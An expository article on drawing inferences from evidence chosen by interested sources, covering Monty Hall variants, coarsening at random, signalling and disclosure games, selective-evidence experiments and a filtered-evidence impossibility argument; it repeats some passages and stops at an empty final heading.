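# Inference from sources that have objectives of their own

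## Why it matters who produced the evidence

Inference from interested sources means drawing conclusions from evidence supplied by someone with a stake in those conclusions. Game theory, statistics and the theory of knowledge all deal with this problem. Ordinary statistical inference treats an observation as the truth plus noise. A thermometer may be off by a degree in either direction, and a statistician who knows how often it errs can allow for the error. A salesman's account of a used car needs different treatment because he knows more about the car than the buyer does, gains if the buyer thinks well of it, and chooses his words with the buyer's likely reaction in mind.

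The source, called the sender in game theory, is the party that produces or selects the observation and cares what others conclude from it. The receiver draws the inference and acts on it.

### One open door, three hosts

In the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle named after an American game-show host, the answer depends on the source of the evidence. Marilyn vos Savant published the best-known version in her *Parade* magazine column in September 1990. A car stands behind one of three doors and goats stand behind the other two. The player picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and asks whether the player wants to switch to door 2. Vos Savant advised switching. She estimated that she received 10,000 letters, most of them disagreeing, and *Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (Tierney, 1991) reported that close to 1,000 of the critical letters were signed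 by people with doctorates.

In the Monty Hall problem, a player picks one of three doors, one hiding a car and the others goats, and the host then opens door 3, reveals a goat, and offers a switch to the other closed door. Whether the player should switch depends on why the host opened that door and made the offer, which the player cannot see. If he opened one of the other two doors by accident and it happened to hide a goat, he is a source of noise, and switching wins half the time. *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl* (Rosenthal, 2008) describes this case, with a host who slips on a banana peel. If the host must always open another door and show a goat, and tosses a coin when both remaining doors hide goats, he follows a fixed rule, and switching wins two times in three. If he wants to keep the car and offers the switch only to players whose first pick was right, he is an agent with an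 objective, and switching never wins.

| Host | Chance he shows a goat behind door 3 if the car is behind door 1 | Same chance if the car is behind door 2 | Switching wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens one of the other doors at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always shows a goat and offers the switch | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Offers the switch only when the first pick is right | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Tierney played two of these games against Hall himself, at Hall's dining table. He won four cars in ten rounds of sticking and eight in ten rounds of switching. Hall then reread the column and noticed that it did not require the host to offer a switch. Tierney won no cars in the next ten rounds. When his first pick was wrong, Hall opened that door at once and awarded the goat, and when it was right, Hall invited him to switch. Ten rounds is a tiny sample, but the advice to switch would have failed in a larger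 one too, because Hall now offered a switch only when it would lose. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard statistician, told the newspaper that, strictly, nobody could answer the question without knowing the host's motivation.

Vos Savant replied that readers had no good reason to see the host as more than "an agent of chance". Fallis and Lewis agree in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, arguing that people tell puzzles loosely and that it is usually clear how the reader should fill the gaps. Mueser and Granberg (1999), in *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited*, give the gaps more weight. They suggest that people who insist on keeping their first door may be applying a habit that serves them well against opponents. If a host wants to keep the car and can choose when to offer a switch, he does best to offer it more often when the first pick was right than when it was wrong, so sticking is sensible against him.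 This explanation seems too generous to the people who wrote the angry letters. The mathematicians whom Tierney quotes thought that two closed doors meant even odds, and did not suspect the host of anything. Hall said that contestants on his show also assumed the odds were even.

### The reporting rule as a likelihood

All three answers come from one formula. Let r(m | s) be the probability that the source sends message m when the true state of the world is s. This function is the source's reporting rule. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then becomes

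Pr(s | m) = Pr(s) × r(m | s) ÷ [the sum of Pr(t) × r(m | t) over every possible state t].

Odds are often easier to work with. The odds of one state against another after the message equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the message in the first state divided by its probability in the second. The car starts out equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 2, so the odds after the message equal the likelihood ratio. For door 2 against door 1, that ratio is 1 with the slipping host, 2 with the host under orders and 0 with the host who guards the car. These ratios are the table's third column divided by its second.

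The usual explanation of the two-thirds answer skips this step. In that explanation, the first pick had one chance in three of being right, and still does because the host was always going to show a goat. Rosenthal calls this solution "shaky" because the first pick also had one chance in three before the banana peel, yet the answer in that case is a half. Fallis and Lewis list more than twenty books, articles and videos that reach the right answer by similar shortcuts. They advise asking how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. Eliminating the hypotheses that the evidence rules out is not enough, since the evidence may also favour one of the remaining hypotheses over another.

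In the Monty Hall problem, a host who obeys the standard rules can still choose which door to open when the player has picked the car, and how he chooses affects the odds. Gill (2010), in *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle*, writes q for the chance that the host opens door 3 when the player has picked door 1 and the car is behind it. If the host opens door 3, the odds in favour of switching are 1 to q, so switching wins with probability 1/(1 + q). Switching is certain to win if he opens door 3 only when he has to (q = 0), because the car must then be behind door 2, but it wins only half the time if he opens door 3 whenever he can (q = 1).

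Textbooks generally set q to one half. Gill objects that nothing in the story justifies this, and that statisticians who fill every gap with a uniform distribution are fitting the problem to their favourite tool. He prefers to treat the puzzle as a game in which the player wants the car and the host wants to keep it. A player who picks a door at random and always switches wins with probability two thirds, whatever q is. A host who hides the car at random and tosses a fair coin when he has a choice can keep any player from doing better. This is a good answer to ignorance about q, but it works only because the host must open a door and offer the switch. Without that duty, the most the player can guarantee herself falls from two thirds to one third, which she gets by picking at random and never switching. The host can keep her from doing better by never opening a door.

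### Being told X, and X being true

Naive conditioning means updating on the content of a message as though it had arrived by chance. The player who reasons "door 3 has a goat, so doors 1 and 2 are equally likely" is doing this. She updates only on the fact that door 3 hides a goat and ignores the fact that this host chose to show it to her.

The same error can arise without a game show or an adversary. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which someone learns the outcome of a die roll and reports either "one to four" or "three to six", choosing at random when both are true. Suppose the die is fair and the report is "one to four". A one or a two always produces this report, but a three or a four produces it only half the time. The four outcomes therefore have weights 1, 1, ½ and ½, and the probability of a three or a four is one third. Naive conditioning gives one half.

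When is naive conditioning safe? Let U be the set of states in which the content of the message is true. The condition is that

r(U | s) = r(U | t) for every pair of states s and t in U that have positive probability.

For conditioning on U to be correct, the chance of being told U must be the same in every state where U holds. That chance then cancels from the top and bottom of Bayes' formula, leaving the ordinary conditional probability. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random, because a report such as "one to four" is a coarser description than the exact number. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern credit Heitjan and Rubin (1991) with showing that the condition is necessary and sufficient.

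Grünwald and Halpern show that naive conditioning, which takes a report as true but ignores how it was chosen, is seldom correct. It is guaranteed to be correct only when the possible reports never overlap, so that each state allows exactly one true report. With two overlapping reports, both sometimes given, it fails unless the overlap has probability zero or one. Their main example is the three-prisoners puzzle, in which two of the prisoners a, b and c will die, and a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will. Naive conditioning lowers a's chance of dying from two thirds to one half whichever name he hears, which cannot be right. If the jailer avoids naming c whenever he can, the naive answer of one half is correct when he names b. But when he names c, b must be the survivor, and a is certain to die. The jailer tells the truth in both cases, and a's inference from the name c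 depends almost entirely on knowing that the jailer prefers to name b.

The condition does hold in some cases. One is when an observer chooses an instrument at random, without regard to the state, and reports whatever it shows, provided that each instrument sorts the states into readings that do not overlap. Much of the statistics of missing data relies on a similar assumption. When patients drop out of a drug trial, the analyst would like to assume that the drug affected them as it affected those who stayed. Grünwald and Halpern mention a study in which the physicians thought otherwise, although nobody was trying to mislead anyone.

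A source with an objective systematically violates coarsening at random, the condition that a report is equally likely in every state where it is true. The source sends a message when it serves that objective, and whether it does usually depends on the state, so the chance of sending the message varies among the states where it is true. The receiver cannot count on detecting this from the messages alone. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved in 1997, as Grünwald and Halpern relate, that when the number of possible reports is finite, any pattern of report frequencies is compatible with coarsening at random, though the fit may require giving probability zero to states the receiver had thought possible. To find out how a source selects its reports, the receiver has to check some of them against the truth or reason from what the source wants.

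### Sources that respond to their readers

If a bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy, its owner can subtract two, and the scale's error stays the same. But when employers learn to discount "excellent" in letters of recommendation, referees start writing "outstanding". An agent's reporting rule and the right way to read its messages depend on each other, which is not true of a biased instrument. Calibration on past data cannot remove this circularity, because the data come from a time when people read the messages differently.

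In a demonstration, Tierney picked door 1 and Hall showed him a goat behind door 3. Hall then offered the reporter $3,000 not to switch to door 2 and raised the offer in steps to $5,000. Tierney switched and got a goat. "The higher I got, the more you thought the car was behind Door 2," Hall explained. The bluff works only on a contestant who takes a high offer as a sign that the host is protecting the other door. If the contestant has learned to see high offers as bait, Hall should make them when the car really is behind door 2, and a contestant who knows that should switch after all. People stop reasoning this way after a step or two, which models of limited strategic reasoning allow for.

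In game theory, a source's reporting rule and a receiver's way of interpreting reports form an equilibrium when neither party gains by changing its own part. The source can do no better with another rule, given how the receiver interprets its reports. The receiver updates her beliefs by Bayes' formula, taking the source's rule as given, and chooses the best action for those beliefs.

A small example shows the kinds of outcome this allows. A business wants a loan from a bank. The business knows whether it is sound or shaky, but the bank knows only that one applicant in three is sound. The loan is worth 10 to either type of business. The bank gains 10 by lending to a sound business and loses 10 by lending to a shaky one, so it is willing to lend only if the chance of soundness is at least one half. The business has two possible messages, which are to pass an audit before applying or to go without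 one. The audit costs a sound business 2 and a shaky one 12, because a shaky business has to put its accounts in order first.

In one equilibrium, sound businesses pass the audit, shaky ones go without, and the bank lends to those that passed. A sound business nets 8, while a shaky one would lose 2 by imitating it. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium because each type sends a different message, so the bank learns which businesses are sound.

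If the audit costs a shaky business only 6, separation fails, because imitating a sound business would bring it a gain of 4. But if every business passed an audit, the chance that an audited applicant was sound would be back at one third, and the bank could not keep lending to all of them. In equilibrium, every sound business passes the audit and so do half of the shaky ones. Of six applicants, two are sound and two of the four shaky ones have imitated them, so an audited applicant is sound with probability one half. In odds, a prior of 1 to 2 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 2 gives 1 to 1. The bank is then indifferent between lending and refusing, and it lends to six audited applicants in ten. That leaves a shaky business indifferent about getting an audit, since 0.6 × 10 − 6 = 0. This equilibrium is partly revealing, because a missing audit proves that a business is shaky but an audit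 only doubles the odds that it is sound.

There is also a pooling equilibrium, in which both types send the same message and the bank learns nothing. No business passes an audit, and the bank lends to no one. This equilibrium exists at either cost, alongside the more informative outcome. So a receiver who knows every payoff may still not know what a message means, because the meaning depends on which equilibrium the parties are in.

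### Messages nobody expected

The pooling outcome depends on a belief that the bank never has to test. If no business ever passes an audit, Bayes' formula gives zero divided by zero for the probability that an audited business is sound. Under perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the standard definition of equilibrium in such games, the bank may then believe anything about an audited business. Suppose it believes that such a business is no more likely to be sound than any other. Then it refuses the loan, a sound business has no reason to spend 2 on an audit, and the bank never sees a case that might correct its belief.

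Theorists have tried to rule out the less reasonable beliefs. Under the intuitive criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in the 1980s, the receiver gives no weight to types that could not gain from the unexpected message however favourably she responded. If the audit costs a shaky business 12, that type loses even if it gets the loan. The bank should therefore credit the audit to a sound business and lend, which rules out the pooling outcome. At a cost of 6, both types could gain, and the criterion does not help. Stricter tests compare how likely a loan must be for each type to gain. A sound business gains if its chance of a loan exceeds 20 per cent, and a shaky one only above 60 per cent, so the bank should still credit the audit to the sound type. All of these tests assume that the unexpected message was deliberate. They do not apply if it was a clerk's mistake, and if the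 message never occurs, there are no data to settle the question.

Outside the models, a receiver may not even know all the messages she could receive. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a puzzle by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen in which a lost soldier, Judy Benjamin, radios her headquarters. She hears that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the headquarters company's area, and then the radio dies. To update her beliefs properly, she needs to know what else headquarters might have said and under what circumstances, and she could hardly have worked that out before hearing the message.

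### Four questions about a source

Some messages are verifiable, meaning that the source can withhold them but cannot falsify them. Examples include a tax receipt and the goat that Monty Hall reveals behind door 3. The receiver can trust the content of such a message and only has to ask why the source sent it rather than another.

When a source can lie, it matters what lying would cost it. Had the bank only asked applicants to state that they were sound, both types would have said so and the bank would have ignored them. Such a statement is cheap talk, meaning that it costs nothing, binds nobody, and can't be checked. The audit is a costly signal, an action that costs some types of source more than others, and the bank can use that difference to tell sound applicants from shaky ones. If the audit cost every business 6, both types would have the same reason to take it.

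The outcome depends on who commits first, meaning who can fix and announce a rule before the other party moves, and be held to it. In the earlier example, an audit costs a shaky business 6 and the bank earns nothing on average. If the bank could bind itself to lend to 59 of every 100 audited applicants, a shaky business would expect 5.9 from the audit, less than it costs, and would stay away. Sound businesses would still apply, and the bank would earn about 2 per applicant. The promise is hard to keep, because once only sound businesses pass the audit, the bank would like to lend to all 100, and if applicants foresee that, the shaky ones return. Sources can also commit, for instance by fixing what they will publish before they know the results.

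What a receiver can infer from evidence depends on what it knows about the source's aims. The bank could work out what an audit was worth because it knew that every applicant wanted the loan. Hall's contestants knew less about his aims. A hostile host offers the switch only when the first pick is right, which happens one time in three, and a friendly host offers it only when the first pick is wrong, which happens two times in three. A contestant who gets the offer should therefore switch if, before the game, she put the chance of a friendly host above one in three.

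## An advocate who tells only truths but chooses which

The law may forbid an advocate to lie but let him choose which facts to mention. Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates this in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a story about two sealed boxes, A and B, one of which holds a diamond. Several signs help indicate which box it is, but none is conclusive. For instance, boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to carry a blue stamp. An advocate offers to argue for whichever owner pays him more, and the owner of box B outbids the other. The advocate writes his conclusion, that the diamond is in box B, at the bottom of a sheet of paper. He then fills the space above it with true signs that favour B and leaves out the ones that favour A.

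The conclusion is not evidence of where the diamond is, because the advocate would have written it wherever the diamond was. At most it is evidence about the owners, since the one with the better case may be more willing to pay for an advocate, or the one with the worse case may feel a greater need for one.

A buyer who can examine the boxes can add up the signs herself and ignore the advocate, but one who has only his word has a harder problem. Each of his statements is true and relevant, so it seems she must update on it. But if she conditions naively, an advocate with enough signs to choose from can lead her to any conclusion he likes.

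As in the Monty Hall problem, she has to allow for his rule for choosing what to mention. Here she does that by asking how likely he was to have something like the stamp to mention if the diamond was in B, and how likely if it was in A.

A hired advocate's case can still be informative, because there is usually more evidence to find for a true claim than for a false one. A prosecutor who can name ten eyewitnesses and produce camera footage has given strong evidence, however partisan she is. If her best point is that the accused once got into a fight at school, she has helped the defence, since she would have used stronger evidence if she had it. How strongly a case supports its claim depends on how much evidence the advocate had to choose from.

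### One sign from a larger pile

Suppose that each sign favours the advocate's claim with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, independently of the other signs. The advocate holds n signs but can show only one, and he shows a favourable one if he can. He has at least one favourable sign with probability 1 − 0.3ⁿ if the claim is true and 1 − 0.6ⁿ if it is false. If he shows a favourable sign, the likelihood ratio is therefore (1 − 0.3ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.6ⁿ). If he does not, the ratio is 0.3ⁿ ÷ 0.6ⁿ, or 0.5ⁿ.

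| Signs he holds | Likelihood ratio if he shows a favourable sign | Even odds become | Likelihood ratio if he cannot | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 64% | 0.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.42 | 59% | 0.25 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.006 | 50.2% | 0.001 | 0.1% |

Suppose each sign independently favours an advocate's claim 70 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 40 per cent of the time if it is false, and the listener starts at even odds. If the advocate has only one sign, he cannot select, so the listener can treat it as a chance observation. A favourable sign is then 1.75 times as likely if the claim is true, which raises the listener's confidence to 64 per cent. An advocate with ten signs can find a favourable one 99.4 per cent of the time even when his claim is false, so showing one is almost no evidence for the claim. Failing to find one would be nearly conclusive evidence against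 it, but that hardly ever happens. A naive listener ignores how many signs the advocate had to choose from and ends up at 64 per cent in both cases.

To read a failure this way, the listener must know which side the advocate is on. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that an advocate might make a weak case for box A because the owner of box B is paying him.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* gives the usual theory of adversarial trials, which is that one side or the other has a motive to present each piece of evidence, so the court sees everything. This works only if the advocates are also allowed to present it all. Suppose that two opposed advocates draw on the same ten signs and each may show only one. The chance that the court hears one sign in each direction is 97.2 per cent if the claim is true and 99.4 per cent if it is false. The court therefore learns almost nothing from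 hearing them, and a 50 per cent probability that the claim is true falls only to 49.4 per cent. If each advocate may show as many signs as he likes, the court sees all ten.

### When the speech ends

Suppose a single advocate shows every favourable sign he has. A listener who knows that the advocate holds ten signs can infer that the rest are unfavourable. Each favourable sign multiplies the odds by 1.75, and each missing one multiplies them by 0.5. If he shows seven, the odds are 1.75⁷ × 0.5³, or about 6.3 to 1 in favour of his claim. If he shows five, they are about 2 to 1 against it, even though every sign he showed supports it.

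The listener also has to decide what to believe while the advocate is still talking. One commenter proposed that she should lower her probability as soon as a hired advocate begins, then let his points raise it again. Yudkowsky replied that her probability should start at one half, rise with each point, and drop sharply when the advocate says "Therefore", because she learns only then that he has no more points. Another commenter, "g", argued that if lightning kills the advocate just after he announces which box he will argue for, the listener has learned almost nothing and should stay at about one half. This seems right, and it is a reason not to lower the probability at the outset.

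The following figures are for an advocate with ten signs and a listener who starts from even odds. In the third column, the listener has just heard the last sign counted and does not yet know whether another is coming.

| Favourable signs so far | Naive listener | Informed listener, speech perhaps unfinished | Informed listener, speech over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84% | 55% | 4% |
| 5 | 94% | 72% | 34% |
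| 7 | 98% | 92% | 86% |

The third column treats all favourable signs as equally strong. When they differ in strength, the listener can learn something sooner, because people seldom open with their weakest arguments, as "g" also noted. Several weak arguments at the start therefore already count against the case.

### A listener who is wrong about the rule

These calculations depend on knowing how the advocate chooses. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to be biased two to one towards heads or two to one towards tails. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how they chose which flips to report.

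*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, a follow-up to the essay, works out two cases. If the reporter always reports those three flips, whatever they show, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads, a probability of 89 per cent. If he reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6 per cent. A reporter might also mention three heads whenever he has at least three. He can do this 99.7 per cent of the time with a coin that favours heads and 70 per cent of the time with one that favours tails, so the probability that the coin favours heads is 59 per cent.

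A listener who knows the rule a reporter uses to select facts can allow for it. A listener who wrongly believes the reporter is impartial can be badly misled. For example, a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time will give about 100 tails in 10,000 flips, enough for a reporter who mentions only the tails to make a convincing case that the coin favours them. More flips make the error worse because they give the reporter more tails to report. Comparing several reporters helps if one of them filters differently from the rest, but not if they all face the same pressure. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* describes a hypothetical community that punishes members who report more than one fact favourable to a rival camp for every three favourable to its own. Members who respect the limit all slant their reports the same way, so comparing the reports does not reveal the bias. The paper's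 proposed remedy, based on the principle that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind", is for members to announce what they leave out.

A listener may know that the advocate picks his best sign but not how many he picked it from. Suppose the advocate is equally likely to hold one sign or ten, and may show only one. A favourable sign then has a likelihood ratio of 1.22, which turns even odds into 55 per cent. Failure to show a favourable sign has a ratio of about 0.5, compared with 0.001 if the advocate were known to hold ten, because nearly all advocates who fail had only one sign. An advocate with ten signs, none of them favourable, therefore benefits from the listener's uncertainty.

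*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2024) studies this uncertainty when the source has a large dataset and may submit any part of it. The receiver can see how much data the source submits but not how much he collected. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, a source with bad news drops observations until the rest looks like a complete dataset from a better state.

With the earlier probabilities, an advocate for a false claim who has collected 1,000 signs will have about 400 favourable and 600 unfavourable ones. If he submits the 400 with 171 of the others, the result looks exactly like the full file of an advocate with a true claim and 571 signs. The receiver therefore has reason to suspect the honest advocate, even though he discloses everything. If nobody can collect more than 1,000 signs, an honest advocate with 600 or more is safe, because an advocate for a false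 claim won't have enough favourable signs to match his. Gao finds that imitation increases with the receiver's uncertainty about the amount of data. If she knows the amount exactly, imitation stops and she learns the state.

Yudkowsky warns against ignoring an argument just because an interested party selected the evidence. Someone who is annoyed by an argument against her own view usually knows the subject already, including the best points on her side. Her opponent's selection therefore gives her no reason to think there are points in her favour that she has not heard, and the evidence he presents still counts. She should worry about selection most when she is hearing of a question for the first time and from one side only.

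### The best K of N

The economist Paul Milgrom published a general model of this problem in 1981. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for the laboratory. The state of the world is a number θ. The source sees θ and N signals, which are independent given θ. Higher signals point to higher states, meaning that if f(s | θ) is the probability of signal s in state θ, then f(s | θ′) ÷ f(s | θ) rises with s whenever θ′ > θ. The source may show up to K of the signals and can't falsify any. The receiver then chooses a number a and loses (a − θ)², so her best choice is her expectation of θ given what she has seen. The source's payoff is a, so he always wants her estimate to be as high as possible.

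In one equilibrium, the source shows his K highest signals. The receiver assumes that each signal he withheld is no higher than the lowest he showed. If he shows fewer than K, she assumes that every signal he withheld has the lowest possible value. The source then has no reason to change what he shows, because replacing a high signal with a lower one, or omitting it, can only reduce her estimate.

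A source in this model can mislead by concealment or by selection. Concealment is showing less than he could in order to hide bad evidence, and it is the only option when K equals N. Selection is showing the most favourable items when there isn't room for all of them, which requires N to be greater than K. In Milgrom's version the source sees only the signals. Farina and colleagues let him see the state as well, so a larger N gives him more choice but no more knowledge. He therefore knows more than he can prove, which allows other equilibria. In one of them no source shows anything, because the receiver would take any disclosure as a sign of the worst state. Farina and colleagues set such equilibria aside by requiring that better evidence get a better response, as it did in 90 per cent of the comparisons in their data.

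Informativeness here is the correlation between the state and the receiver's action, which is 0 if she learns nothing and 1 if she always learns the state. In this equilibrium, informativeness rises with K if N stays fixed. It also rises when K and N grow together, because the receiver sees more evidence and none of it is selected. If K stays fixed and N grows without limit, informativeness falls to zero, since every source eventually finds K signals of the best kind.

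As the advocate gets more signs to choose from, the correlation can rise before it falls towards zero. For an advocate who can show only one sign, the correlation is 0.30 when he has one to choose from, 0.32 when he has two, 0.29 when he has three and 0.05 when he has ten. Going from one sign to two makes a favourable sign weaker evidence, but it makes a failure to show one stronger evidence, and such failures still happen more than a fifth of the time. With ten signs, they are too rare to matter. A receiver would therefore do better to let this advocate pick from two signs than to give him one at random.

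### Urns, balls and 414 students

Farina and colleagues tested the model on 414 undergraduates at Columbia University and New York University in 2023. An urn was red or yellow with equal probability and held balls marked A, B, C or D. The shares of each letter were 45, 25, 20 and 10 per cent in the red urn, and 10, 20, 25 and 45 per cent in the yellow urn. The sender saw the colour of the urn and N balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver up to K of them. The receiver then stated a probability that the urn was red. Her chance of a prize rose with her accuracy, while the sender earned more the higher the probability she stated, whatever the urn's colour.

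The game had six versions, with K set to 1 or 3 and N set to K, 10 or 50. Each student played one version for 30 rounds, keeping the same role but changing partners. The analysis uses the last 15 rounds, after the students had time to learn.

When K equalled N, senders concealed some of their balls, leaving about a third of the places empty, more than the theory allows. When they had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they selected instead, filling between 95 and 100 per cent of the places, mostly with their best balls.

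The next table gives the informativeness that the equilibrium predicts, the informativeness of the senders' actual behavior for an ideal receiver who knew their habits, and the informativeness that remained after real receivers guessed.

| Balls shown (K) | Balls held (N) | Equilibrium | Senders' behaviour | With real receivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
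| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

The senders' figures move in the directions the theory predicts, including the rise from 3 balls to 10 when K is 3, though several of the changes are not statistically significant. The largest departure from the theory is in the versions with 50 balls, where senders gave away much more than they would in equilibrium. With one place to fill, the equilibrium figure is 0.06 and the observed figure is 0.38.

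A minority of senders account for much of this. Farina and colleagues sorted senders into three groups by how far their messages fell short of the best available ones, measured separately for red and yellow urns. The largest group played close to the equilibrium. A smaller group showed their best balls when the urn was red, but when it was yellow they held those balls back and often showed their worst. The researchers call this group "deception averse", since a true but unrepresentative ball would have misled the receiver. The group made up 17 per cent of senders when K was 3 and N was 50, and 9 per cent when N was 10. With 50 balls, they earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for senders who played close to the equilibrium.

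Confusion about the rules would not explain why these senders chose so well when the urn was red, so scruples of some kind are a plausible explanation. But the stakes were small, and the senders had no client. An advocate who persuades for a living may have fewer scruples, or may lose clients to someone with fewer. A receiver who faces professionals should probably expect a value closer to 0.06 than to 0.38.

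Receivers partly allowed for the sender's selection. When shown a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82 per cent on average if the sender had held one ball, and at 64 per cent if he had held fifty. In equilibrium the second figure should be about 50 per cent, because a yellow urn yields at least one A in fifty draws 99.5 per cent of the time. Some senders' scruples justified a somewhat higher guess, but receivers were too trusting even so. When K was 3, receivers lowered their guesses by 28 points for messages of the same quality if the sender had held 50 balls rather than 3, whereas the best response to senders' actual behaviour was to lower them by 43.

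### Selection and mandatory disclosure

On average, receivers guessed too high in all six versions. Farina and colleagues compare the errors by type of evidence. When the sender had no choice of balls and showed everything, receivers overestimated by 5 points with one ball and underestimated by 3 with three, though the second error was not statistically significant. When he showed nothing, they overestimated by 10 and 15 points respectively. When he filled every place from a larger pool, they overestimated by 5 to 12 points. Selection and concealment led to errors of similar size. Selection caused more error overall because it occurred in nearly every round with a large pool, while concealment occurred in about a third of the rounds without one.

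This is clear in the averages when K is 1, where the overall error rises from 7 points to between 10 and 12. When K is 3, the average error is about 5 points with either 3 or 10 balls, and the increase appears only after adjusting for message quality. The finding is about errors in reading the evidence. Receivers do not always learn less when senders can select, and they learned most in the version with 3 places and 10 balls.

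Farina and colleagues suggest that a single mistake explains both kinds of error. In their account, some receivers are sophisticated and the rest take everything at face value, applying naive conditioning. The naive receivers neglect selection when they see evidence and infer nothing when they don't. A fixed mixture of the two types fits the pattern across all six versions.

Regulators often respond to one-sided evidence with mandatory disclosure, which here means the source must fill all K places. When N is much larger than K, the rule would change almost nothing, because sources fill the places anyway. When K equals N, it would stop some sources from hiding bad evidence, but it would also stop deception-averse sources from withholding good evidence when the state is bad. A comparison of the senders' figures with the equilibrium figures suggests that informativeness would fall slightly,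 from 0.46 to 0.44 with one ball and from 0.73 to 0.69 with three. Real receivers might still gain if they no longer had to interpret empty messages. In a simulation of the one-ball version, mandatory disclosure left informativeness at 0.32 if receivers kept their habits, and raised it to 0.34 if their average response to each message became correct.

Reducing selection is harder, because a regulator can see when a source leaves a place empty but cannot easily see what it passed over. Requiring more evidence helps. A recruiter who asks for two letters of recommendation instead of one raises K, and she learns more if she has time to read both. She could also dictate which items applicants must report, which in effect lowers N, but this can backfire. In the experiment, senders who could pick 3 balls out of 10 conveyed more than senders who had only 3. Summaries such as nutrition labels fit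 in limited room, but they lose some detail and someone has to verify them.

### Can a listener allow for every rule?

The examples so far give the listener a short list of rules that the speaker might be following. An open-minded listener should allow for many more. Demski, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that she cannot do this and also trust the speaker completely. He labels the result a theorem or conjecture and offers a sketch of a proof. It concerns a listener who hears an unending series of statements, and it holds that she cannot have all four of these properties:

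- She has a rich hypothesis space. For every list of statements that a computer program could generate, she gives some positive probability to the speaker's working through that list.
- She trusts the speaker's honesty. Given that he claims X, she is certain of X.
- Her beliefs are minimally consistent. The probabilities she gives to a statement and to its negation add up to no more than one.
- Her beliefs are computable, so that a program could work them out.

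Suppose the speaker recites theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. One of the listener's hypotheses is that he will eventually state all the theorems and nothing else. This hypothesis makes distinctive predictions, so after a finite number of correct ones she may give it a probability above one half. She then gives a probability above one half to his eventually stating each theorem he has not yet reached. Since she trusts him, she must give each of those theorems a probability above one half and, to be consistent, put its negation below one half.

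The same reasoning applies to every theorem. A program that calculated her beliefs could therefore separate the theorems of arithmetic from the statements that arithmetic refutes, by checking whether her probability for each is above or below one half. Logicians have shown that no program can do that, so her beliefs are not computable.

One commenter asked why the listener couldn't be mistaken about what the theorems are and give a low probability to the speaker ever claiming a particular one. Demski replied that the hypothesis settles when the speaker will make that claim. If the listener gives the hypothesis a probability above one half, she must give at least that probability to anything that follows from it. The Bayesian account of belief assumes that she already knows everything a hypothesis implies, so it can't represent consequences she has yet to work out.

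The commenters also doubted that the argument had anything to do with filtered evidence. They thought the problem came from assuming that the listener can foresee everything the speaker will ever say, whether or not the speaker is honest. Demski answered that each of his assumptions is compatible with having a perfect model of the speaker, and that the contradiction requires all of them. He conceded, though, that the argument had come from his own confusion about filtered evidence, and that as research it would be better framed as a negative result about reasoning under mathematical uncertainty. The commenters seem to have the stronger case. The speaker in the proof eventually leaves nothing out and has no conclusion to push. The argument is relevant to advocates only because the usual advice is to consider every rule an advocate might be following, which a listener with finite computing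 power cannot always do.

Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, attributed the difficulty to the honesty condition, which covers everything the speaker will ever say. She recast the problem with a learner called Alice. Bob asks Alice yes-or-no questions and rewards her for correct answers, while Carol tells her questions together with their answers. Alice cannot feasibly both represent the claim that everything Carol will ever say is correct and predict Carol in full. But Alice can represent the weaker claim that whatever Carol says within the next 1,000 steps is correct. She can learn this using hypotheses that describe only part of what she will observe, and she will then correctly answer any question that Carol has covered or will cover within that limit.

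In a later variant of Kosoy's example, Alice can learn that Carol is perfectly honest, and she can learn to predict Carol, but combining the two is still intractable. Demski objected that giving up perfect honesty departs radically from the standard treatment, in which observing X implies X. He also found it unsatisfying that Alice could not even consider that a speaker might be perfectly honest. Kosoy and Demski agreed that the standard treatment has problems.

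It is less clear how often this matters outside mathematics. *the impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* offers partisan news as a practical case, and a commenter there asked for a mathematical statement and a proof. The proof sketch needs an endless series of statements and complete trust in all of them. By contrast, a buyer listening to one advocate who chooses which of ten signs to report can do the calculation on paper, though it is harder for her to find out that there were ten signs.

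## A seller who may stay silent

If the law forbids lying, a seller who knows a single fact about his product can only prove it or stay silent, whereas an advocate can pick his best points from many. In 1981 the economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each showed that silence may not help the seller. Under certain conditions, every seller except the worst will prove his quality, though no law requires it, and buyers will learn the quality of everything on sale.

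### How silence comes to mean the worst

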